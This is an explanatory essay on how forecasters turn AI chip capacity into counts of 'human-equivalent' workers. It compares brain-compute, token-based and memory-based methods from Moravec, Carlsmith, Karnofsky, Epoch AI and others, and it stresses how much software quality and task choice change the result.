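# Can raw computing power do the work of hundreds of millions of people when the software is weak?

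## What would it mean for computers to match hundreds of millions of minds?

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often express computing power as a number of human minds or workers. They divide the amount of arithmetic that a stock of computer chips can do each second by the amount they attribute to one human brain or one human job. Some of the results run to hundreds of millions. This calculation leaves out the quality of the software, and current programs do some work far better than people and other work badly or not at all.

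Suppose a company owns chips that can do $10^{23}$ arithmetic steps a second. A common estimate puts the human brain at the equivalent of $10^{15}$ steps a second, so the chips can do as much arithmetic as 100 million brains. But the company's programs are worse than people at much of its work. On some tasks the company gets the work of far more than 100 million people, and on others it gets the work of none. Most of the interesting cases lie in between, and working them out takes a few definitions.

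### Arithmetic, models and workers

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Throughput is how much computing a machine or a stock of chips does in a given time, whatever the computing is for. A chip that multiplies random numbers can have the same throughput as one that runs a useful medical program.

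These programs are mostly trained models. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on examples, so engineers don't have to write its rules by hand. Inference is running the finished model, which takes far less computation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to label one picture and took about $10^{19}$ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Counts of AI workers concern inference. Language models do inference in tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps.

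A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does what one person does in a working day on a stated kind of task. The number of people a computer matches therefore depends heavily on the task. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that people do step-by-step calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS (a million computer instructions a second), or less than one instruction a second. AI programs of 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so one such computer matched more than 500 million people at arithmetic. By Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, the same computer had about 1/200,000 of one person's power. The larger figure is relevant to an employer who needs accounts added up, but neither figure helps one who needs nursery staff.

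### Four ways for software to be weak

"Software quality" covers four separate things here, and extra hardware does not help equally with all of them.

A program is more efficient if it needs less computing to produce a result of the same quality. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives an example from a magazine story about a programmer who wanted to imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, perfectly in software. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, but the perfect imitation struggled to keep up on a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations, which look nearly the same to the player, had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

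Task range is the set of tasks a program can do with a realistic amount of computing. A spreadsheet can add up a year's receipts in an instant, but even a million spreadsheets can't fetch them from a drawer. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by growing computer power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The picture is helpful, but in it the range of tasks grows with hardware alone, which is the claim in dispute.

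Reliability is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose one of the programs that post offices use to read handwritten addresses reads 95 envelopes in 100 correctly. If it sets the other five aside for a clerk, it replaces most of the sorting staff. If it sends them out with the rest of the mail, somebody has to find them, and the program saves less labor.

The last part is how well many copies are organised. Ten supermarket checkouts can serve their queues without any communication between them, but people drafting a contract together must keep track of each other's clauses. Moravec described a similar difficulty with hardware to the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a machine with 4,096 small processors, but slow communication between them limited it to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop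 computer.

### The claim in three strengths

Hardly anybody defends the strongest form of the claim, that enough hardware would by itself do the work of hundreds of millions of people. Carlsmith, for instance, says his estimate of sufficient computing power holds only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

A more moderate version of the claim accepts that the software is weak but holds that it still produces the output of many people on many tasks. The 1998 sums show that this can be true of one narrow task. Measuring how much output real programs produce for the computing they use can settle whether it is true of a large part of paid work.

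The most cautious version of the claim is that computers would match hundreds of millions of minds only once somebody has written human-level software. Until then, the number describes what the hardware could potentially do. This claim could be true even if today's programs were useless, because it depends on how much computing power a human-level program would need and how much hardware exists when it arrives.

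### Where the comparison comes from

Moravec's 1998 paper is a classic attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which would take a computer 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

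Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, one third would probably have sounded plausible too. More importantly, Moravec said his figure was for very efficient programs, so the estimate already assumes good software.

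Moravec did argue that such software would come. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS and the field had stagnated, but once their power began to double yearly, machines started to read text and recognise speech. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided the fields that advanced with hardware because they thought computing power was the constraint there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the constraint was the program's lack of knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous computing power overnight, but he maintained that in the conditions of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his own adviser,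 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had written in many essays that existing computers were already sufficient and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered the case where McCarthy's side is right about the bottleneck. ("Singularity" here means a runaway acceleration of progress once AI systems can improve AI.) They broke down the argument of Moravec and others into steps: hardware beyond the brain's power will become cheap within several decades, human-level software would probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The second step is the doubtful one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number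 of people in computer science about twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights that come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

That history counts against the idea that hardware is enough by itself, but less decisively than it seemed to in 2010, because training has made hardware and software harder to separate. As Carlsmith points out, training turns computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. More hardware can therefore lead to better software, though this also requires data and a training method that works.

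### Why late software would mean many copies at once

If software is the bottleneck, chips keep getting cheaper until it is ready. The result is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the software comes first, each system is very expensive to run, and such systems stay rare for a while.

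In a 1998 toy model, Moravec assumed that the price of computing halves every year. Suppose that the richest project in the world can just afford the hardware for one human-level program, but nobody knows how to write the program. If it arrives ten years later, the same money runs about a thousand copies. After twenty years it runs about a million, and after twenty-eight years about 268 million. No second breakthrough is needed, because software can be copied perfectly. Moravec had made this point about the speech programs of his day, which took months or years to train but reached every customer already trained. The owner could also use the extra hardware to run programs faster instead of running more copies. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time it exists to run AI systems at far more than human speed.

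Sandberg concluded from this that people should expect a sudden start if they think the software will come late, but a gradual one if they think it will come soon, because the first system will then use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford.

This division is too neat for two reasons. First, software may not reach human level all at once. If programs become good enough at one task after another, the spare hardware will come into use task by task, and there may be no single day on which the copies appear. Second, an early system may leave plenty of computing to spare, because training a model takes far more computing than running it once. The computing that trained Carlsmith's image classifier would have been enough to label a billion pictures. A project that has enough computing to train a model may well be able to run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends, without a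 long wait for more hardware.

Byrnes thinks the overhang already exists. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with a high-end graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, after a few years of work on making the AI more efficient. His standard for "human-level" was the mathematician John von Neumann. About 130,000 of these cards had apparently been sold by then, so if he is right, gaming PCs alone could have run more than 100,000 such AIs. The median estimate from the 108 people who had answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus was $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times the $10^{14}$ that Byrnes considered more than enough, although their question set a much lower bar for the AI.

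### How much computing does a brain do?

A disagreement of that size is normal in this field. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most, explained in his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, and each carries perhaps 0.1 to 1 signal a second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If a model of the brain uses 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, it needs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

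Carlsmith repeated Moravec's exercise with the retina and found that the answer depends heavily on which program stands in for it. Moravec's edge detector leads to $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second for the whole brain, while recent neural-network models of retinal cells lead to $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Physics sets a rough ceiling of about $7 \times 10^{21}$ standard FLOP/s, which is what an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts. Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and he gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. Earlier estimates that he collected range from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{43}$, with the highest figure for a simulation of single molecules. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements for running a copy of a brain "radically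 uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail the copy needs.

Writers who count minds still have to choose how much computing power to count as one mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$ and treats the resulting "brain-equivalents" as a unit of reference, without claiming that this much computing reproduces a mind. The company with $10^{23}$ FLOP/s would have 100 million minds by the first figure and 10 million brain-equivalents by the second.

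| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Basis | Brains in $10^{23}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10 billion |
| $10^{14}$ | Byrnes | 1 billion |
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 100 million |
| $10^{16}$ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10 million |
| $10^{17}$ | High end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 1 million |
| $10^{21}$ | Carlsmith: less than 10% chance of needing more | 100 |

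The chips are the same in every row, yet the count of minds varies by a factor of 10,000 even within the range Carlsmith finds plausible. A headline of "hundreds of millions of minds" may therefore reflect little more than which row the author chose.

The figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is a guess at how much computing power would be enough for software that nobody has yet written. Carlsmith compares his task to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying one old bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, there is no clear way to say how many bricks it "equals". The figure also covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes ample memory and communication, but in practice these are often limited. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to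 store the connections in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate them at every step.

All of this matters most for the conditional version of the claim, which needs an estimate of how much computing a human-level program would use. The moderate version doesn't require any comparison with the brain. For a job that existing software can do, one can measure how much computing a model uses to finish it and divide the company's supply by that amount, so a wasteful program yields a smaller number of workers.

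## How is the number of AI workers calculated from computing power?

The number of AI workers is calculated by dividing the amount of computing that a company, or the whole world, can use to run AI in a day by the amount that an AI system uses to do what one person does in a working day.

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{computing available per day}}{\text{computing per human working day}}$$

Suppose a translation agency rents chips on which its model can write a billion tokens a day. The model writes 500,000 tokens, including drafts and corrections, to translate what one translator handles in a day, so the agency has the equivalent of 2,000 translators. If it switches to a wordier model that needs a million tokens for the same text, the same chips give it the equivalent of 1,000. But translators also call clients to ask what an ambiguous sentence means. If the model can't make those calls,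 no number of tokens will complete that part of the job. There is then nothing to divide by, so the figure of 2,000 covers only the work the model can already do.

Some authors make this division in FLOP, some in tokens, and some in places in a chip's memory. They also treat time differently. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a chip can run for all 168. A million copies that never stop therefore work as many hours as 4.2 million employees, and an author can present either number as the count of workers.

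### Reusing the computers that trained the model

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 somebody would build an AI system able to do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. He estimated that the developer could then use the computing power that had trained the system to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

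His notes contain the figures behind this. He assumed that the system takes $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP/s to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

Karnofsky rounds the result to 300 million years of running time, enough to run 300 million copies for one year. He puts that at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies run day and night, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

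Both inputs are round numbers from a wide range of possible values. Karnofsky took them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of her central estimate, and that training uses ten times her central estimate of the computing power available for it in 2036. Each choice multiplies the number of copies by ten. With her central estimates, the division gives about 3 million copies running for a year.

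But in Cotra's central case, the system needs more training than anyone could afford in 2036, so it arrives later, when its developer has much more computing power. The figure of 3 million therefore doesn't apply to that case, and Karnofsky notes that the population would then be larger than his estimate.

That makes sense, but it oddly implies that the more computing a training method wastes, the larger the resulting workforce. If engineers discovered how to train the same system with $10^{27}$ FLOP, Karnofsky's division would give 300,000 copies instead of 300 million, although the developer would own the same chips and each copy would need as much computing to run as before. The method uses the size of the training run to estimate how much hardware the developer has, which works well only if training took up most of that hardware.

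The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. "Several hundred million copies for a year" is a total amount of computing, and finishing the same training sooner requires machines that deliver computing faster. If the developer trained the system in three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, compared with 317 million if training took a year.

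None of these adjustments addresses how capable the copies are. Karnofsky assumes human-level ability from the start because he is asking what would follow from it, so his estimate is a version of the conditional claim.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same argument but adds speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a very capable model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. He thinks this fits the size of the computing clusters that companies should have by about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If speed and numbers were interchangeable, five million copies at 20 times human speed would equal 100 million workers.

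One fast copy of an AI model often can't replace many slow ones. Amodei points out that the physical world, or the software a copy works with, may respond too slowly for the copy to benefit from its speed. A copy that writes a laboratory protocol in a minute instead of an hour still has to wait two days for the cells to grow, while a hundred slow copies could look after a hundred experiments.

Speed also accounts for most of the total in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. They expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit, to 100 million by the end of 2027. They estimated that the leading company could then use 6% of its computing to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would match the thinking of 50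 million people. At the same rate, all of the company's computing would match about 830 million people, so a forecast can be in the tens or the hundreds of millions depending on the share of its chips that a company uses to run copies.

### Dividing by a brain

For a company that exists today, the calculation can start from its current computing power rather than a guess about a future training run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44%, or 480,000, were used for inference (running models for users) and the rest for training and experiments. By their estimate, those 480,000 could do around $10^{25}$ FLOP a day.

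One way to turn this into people is to use Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for each brain. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per day}}{10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 116{,}000\ \text{workers}$$

Epoch rounds this to 100,000. The result depends most on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s gives anything from about 12 million workers down to 1,200. The calculation also counts 24 hours of brain activity a day for each worker, but counting only an eight-hour working day would give about 350,000.

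The estimate also depends on how much of their peak speed the chips achieve. An H100 can in principle do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple 8-bit operations a second. Epoch's figure of $10^{25}$ FLOP a day works out to only about an eighth of that per chip, because Epoch assumed that chips running a language model achieve 5 to 30% of their peak. This is realistic, since the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's peak figure would give the equivalent of nearly a million brains from the same hardware.

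The brain method would still give 116,000 if the chips used the same FLOP to run a chess program, so it describes hardware reasonably well but a workforce poorly.

### Counting in tokens

Epoch's own count is based on what OpenAI's model GPT-5 consumes rather than on the human brain. The numerator and denominator are therefore both in tokens, and Epoch estimated each in two ways.

To estimate how many tokens the hardware could produce, the researchers guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers used to produce each token. Each active parameter requires about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, $10^{25}$ FLOP a day is enough for roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch gives as 10 to 100 trillion.

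Another estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Continued growth at that rate suggests about 4 billion a day by September. If an average message takes 4,000 tokens, and software developers who pay for direct access add another quarter, GPT-5 produced about 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the hardware and usage estimates has a median of 19 trillion.

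The close agreement is a little misleading. The hardware calculation gives the number of tokens that OpenAI could produce, while the message count gives the number that its customers requested. If customers requested 20 trillion tokens a day and the chips could produce little more, then nearly all of OpenAI's AI workers were already answering questions in ChatGPT, and few were free for other work.

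The next step is to find how many tokens make up a human working day. People think far more than they speak or write, so Epoch began with a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens:

$$\frac{19 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens per day}}{240{,}000\ \text{tokens per worker}} \approx 80\ \text{million workers}$$

This calculation treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought, but there is no particular reason why it should be. Epoch therefore made a second calculation using software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch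 combined the two calculations to reach a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than this, but its own numbers give a ratio of 70 (7 million divided by 100,000), or 60 with the unrounded 116,000. A factor of 500 would require a count of 50 to 58 million workers, well above Epoch's median. The main point still holds, because a 60- or 70-fold gap between two counts of the same chips is very large.

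The number of tokens in a working day affects the result most. It ranges from 240,000 to 8 million across Epoch's two methods, a factor of 33, while the supply of tokens varies by a factor of ten. With the most favourable values, 100 trillion tokens and 240,000 per worker, OpenAI would have had about 420 million workers in 2025. With the least favourable, it would have had 1.25 million. Epoch's estimate is therefore compatible with "hundreds of millions" only if nearly all the uncertain values are favourable.

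Better data would narrow this range but would not produce one correct number, because the number of tokens in a working day differs from job to job. METR's tasks are software tasks, but Epoch notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the same chips can do the work of many more translators than programmers.

Epoch also says that the 7 million applies only to tasks AI can already perform, and that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. The model cannot do some tasks no matter how much computing it uses. Where it can do the work, its low price is a reason to deploy it. At $10 per million tokens, an hour-long debugging task costs $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the hour.

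### When most tokens are old ones

Token counts have become harder to interpret since AI agents started to make up most of the traffic. An agent works in many short steps, and at each step the model needs everything that has happened so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier commands. The model has already processed most of this text, and the chips keep the results of that processing in a cache so that the model doesn't have to repeat it at each step.

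On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average as of August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache, meaning the agents were rereading text that had already been processed. In one call-center consultancy's records, rereading made up 96% of its AI agents' input. Dividing the 7.3 trillion by a worker's daily tokens would therefore count the same text repeatedly and overstate the workforce about sevenfold.

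Epoch's calculation mostly avoids this problem because it concerns tokens that GPT-5 generates, but one of its checks does not. To show that 19 trillion tokens a day is about right, Epoch points to Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. If "processed" includes text that the models only read, the two figures measure different things, and the comparison is weaker support for Epoch's estimate than it appears.

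### Counting researchers who don't exist yet

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and several prominent academics, have since applied Epoch's method to the debate about whether AI could take over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses it to estimate how many automated researchers a leading company could run. They assumed that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, roughly half of Epoch's median. They based the number of tokens in a working day on a set of AI research tasks, on which models had written an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

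$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher}} = 20\ \text{million researchers}$$

They then allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The whole range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a researcher's day of work takes, since they kept the supply of tokens fixed at $10^{13}$. Even the lowest figure is far higher than the thousands of researchers that such companies now employ.

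The figure of 500,000 tokens is the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours, which may not be the amount a model would need to produce what a researcher produces in that time. Runs in which a model stops early or repeats itself until the time runs out also count toward the average. Chan and colleagues' estimate assumes that AI systems reach the level of top experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The count therefore combines the abilities of a future system with the running costs of a present one. If expert-level research needed ten times as many tokens, the central estimate would fall to 2 million.

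To make the methods easier to compare, the table applies each bottom number to the same computing power, the $10^{25}$ FLOP a day that Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2025. It converts tokens to FLOP using GPT-5's 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

| What one working day is assumed to take | FLOP per working day | Workers from $10^{25}$ FLOP a day |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, running for 24 hours | $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 116,000 |
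| Karnofsky's system at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, running for 24 hours | $8.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 1.2 million |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens (METR's software tasks) | $8 \times 10^{16}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 2 million to 125 million |
| 500,000 tokens (Chan and colleagues) | $5 \times 10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 33 million to 200 million |
| 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 70 million to 420 million |

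The comparison with the brain produces the smallest count of AI workers here, although people who distrust large counts often blame it. The largest counts come from treating a day's work as a fairly short piece of text, which a model can write with less than a hundredth of the computing that the brain estimate allows. This is close to the truth for some jobs but leaves out nearly all of the work in others.

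### Counting the memory that agents occupy

All of these calculations treat arithmetic as the scarce resource, which is increasingly wrong for agents. A chip can run out of memory, or of speed in reading from memory, while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle. To produce one token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and read what it has stored about all the earlier text. Many agents can share one fetch of the parameters because they run the same model, but the chip must store each agent's text separately, and an agent that has spent an hour reading files may have hundreds of thousands of tokens.

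Forecasters already account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. *AI 2027* measures computing power by arithmetic speed for most of its forecast but uses memory bandwidth to estimate the number of research agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates how many tokens a second the world's present chips could produce, and it models reading a prompt separately from writing an answer. Writing is the step that depends on memory bandwidth when the context is long.

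For the most recent large count, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with the expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027. This fast memory sits next to the processor in an AI chip. From the shipments, they calculated how many chips manufacturers could build, expressed as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at the same time. An agent here means one uninterrupted session of a leading model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

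Li and Bye conclude that these agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours a week as a full-time employee, so this corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. For comparison, the United States has about 342 million people and an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

The choice of model affects this result most. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion simultaneous agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing power per agent than the leading models. Those agents would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, 11 to 57 times as many as with the leading models. Choosing a still smaller model would raise the number further. A count of agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model they run on and what that model can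 do.

Li and Bye count hours, and they acknowledge that the quality of the work varies. An agent that repeats a failed command all night adds as many hours to the total as one that finishes a report in the same time. Epoch's earlier count is closer to a count of workers in this respect, because it based the number of tokens in a working day partly on tasks that take humans a known amount of time.

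If OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents amount to 7 million workers, then the 100 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 forecasts for the whole world by the end of 2027 would amount to about 1.5 billion workers. Li and Bye's estimate of 140 to 700 million is about a tenth to a half of that. This comparison is rough because the forecasts cover different stocks of chips and count the work differently, but it suggests that memory may be the tighter limit.

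The following month, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* showed more clearly how much the choice of unit matters. It compared the world's chips in mid-2025 and mid-2026. The number of agent requests they could serve at once had grown 4.6-fold, but their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. Counting brains would therefore have given 2.6 times as many workers, and counting agents 4.6 times as many, even if no program had improved.

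The Russian technology site ixbt.com describes the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request is assumed to have 262,000 tokens already in the cache and to add about 1,000 new ones. Under that load, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip, although its advantage in raw arithmetic speed is much smaller. Chips of the GB300's generation provided half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity and about 73% of its capacity to run agents. With shorter contexts, memory would matter less, and the growth rates of these two capacities would presumably be closer.

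These figures come from a model of the hardware, and real systems can deliver less than it predicts. In measurements with Kimi K3, a large Chinese AI model, the GB300 delivered about half the throughput that Epoch's researchers had calculated. If the same gap applied to Li and Bye's count for the leading models, the range would fall from 140–700 million to 70–350 million. Their figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is less likely to have this problem, because they based it on benchmarks of the running model.

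Extra memory does not always make agents cheaper, either. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compared two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, under a load of 384 simultaneous agent sessions. The B300 has 50% more memory and handled more work, but the two performed about equally well after adjusting for the cost of owning and running each chip. A buyer with a fixed budget would have got a similar number of agents from either.

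Li and Bye assume that memory limits how many AI chips the industry can build. A finished chip also needs packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. If packaging turned out to be scarcer than memory, there would be fewer chips and fewer agents. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* interpolates between outside estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Li and Bye also warn that slow construction of data centers could delay when the chips start work.

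Any count of AI workers goes out of date quickly, so it means little without a date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Finally, the number of AI workers depends on how much of the hardware runs agents. The estimate of 140 to 700 million applies only if all of it does, but companies also need chips for training and experiments. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye suppose that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. The leading models would then work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees. At current prices, this would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it keeps growing fivefold annually. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough, and they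 say there could be a glut of agents.

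## Why might poor software still do the work of many people?

A company can own enough chips for millions of AI workers and still find that the workers are bad at most of its jobs. The argument that the count matters anyway has four steps:

1. The stock of AI hardware is very large compared with the computing that one person's work takes.
2. Inefficient software only divides the number of workers by a constant.
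3. Much useful work tolerates mediocre quality.
4. Poor software on enough hardware therefore produces as much as a great many people.

The claim about hardware is the easiest to accept. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 7 million workers, which is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but less than a hundredth of the world's working population. Hardware also grows faster than any workforce. OpenAI's spending on computing more than doubled in the year to mid-2025, from $6 billion to $13 billion, whereas the human population cannot double in a year.

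Inefficient software reduces the number of people whose work a company's chips can do, but that number can still be huge. Suppose the chips would do the work of 100 million people if the company's programs used computing as efficiently as people do. If the programs need 100 times as much computing for the same work, the chips do the work of 1 million people. If they need 10,000 times as much, the chips do the work of 10,000. But if the programs can't do a task at all, buying ten times as many chips doesn't help.

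Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), a post by the researcher Franz Och, describes a program that was bad in the first of these ways. Before Google launched its own translation system in 2006, an early version needed 1,000 machines and 40 hours to translate 1,000 sentences. If a sentence has 20 words and a professional translates 2,500 words a day, the machines did eight days of a translator's work in those 40 hours. Running day and night, they matched the output of about five translators. A year later the system took less than a second per sentence, and the translations were better. At one sentence a second, it would translate as much as nearly 700 translators, though Och doesn't say how many machines the faster version used.

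### Each task has its own exchange rate

The division from the previous section needs a label for the task:

$$\text{workers on task } i = \frac{C}{c_i}$$

Here $C$ is the computing available per day, and $c_i$ is the computing needed to do one human working day of task $i$. If no amount of computing gets the task done, the count is zero. The table uses $10^{25}$ FLOP a day for $C$, which is Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025.

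| Task | Computing per human working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | Under 30,000 steps | Over $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Translating a text in one pass | $7 \times 10^{14}$ to $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP | 2.5 to 15 billion |
| Repairing software | $8 \times 10^{16}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | 2 to 125 million |
| Cooking a complete recipe | No amount is enough | 0 |

For arithmetic, the table uses Moravec's estimate that a person does less than one step a second, and treats each step as one FLOP. The result is the equivalent of about 40 billion human calculators for every person alive, far more than anyone could use.

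For translation, 2,500 words are about 3,300 tokens, and the model has to read the original and write the translation. The estimate assumes a single pass without drafts. A model that thought at length about each sentence might use 50 times as many tokens, and the equivalent number of workers would fall to between 50 and 300 million. The software figures come from the same METR tasks. A day's work on those tasks takes 120 to 1,200 times as many tokens as a day of one-pass translation.

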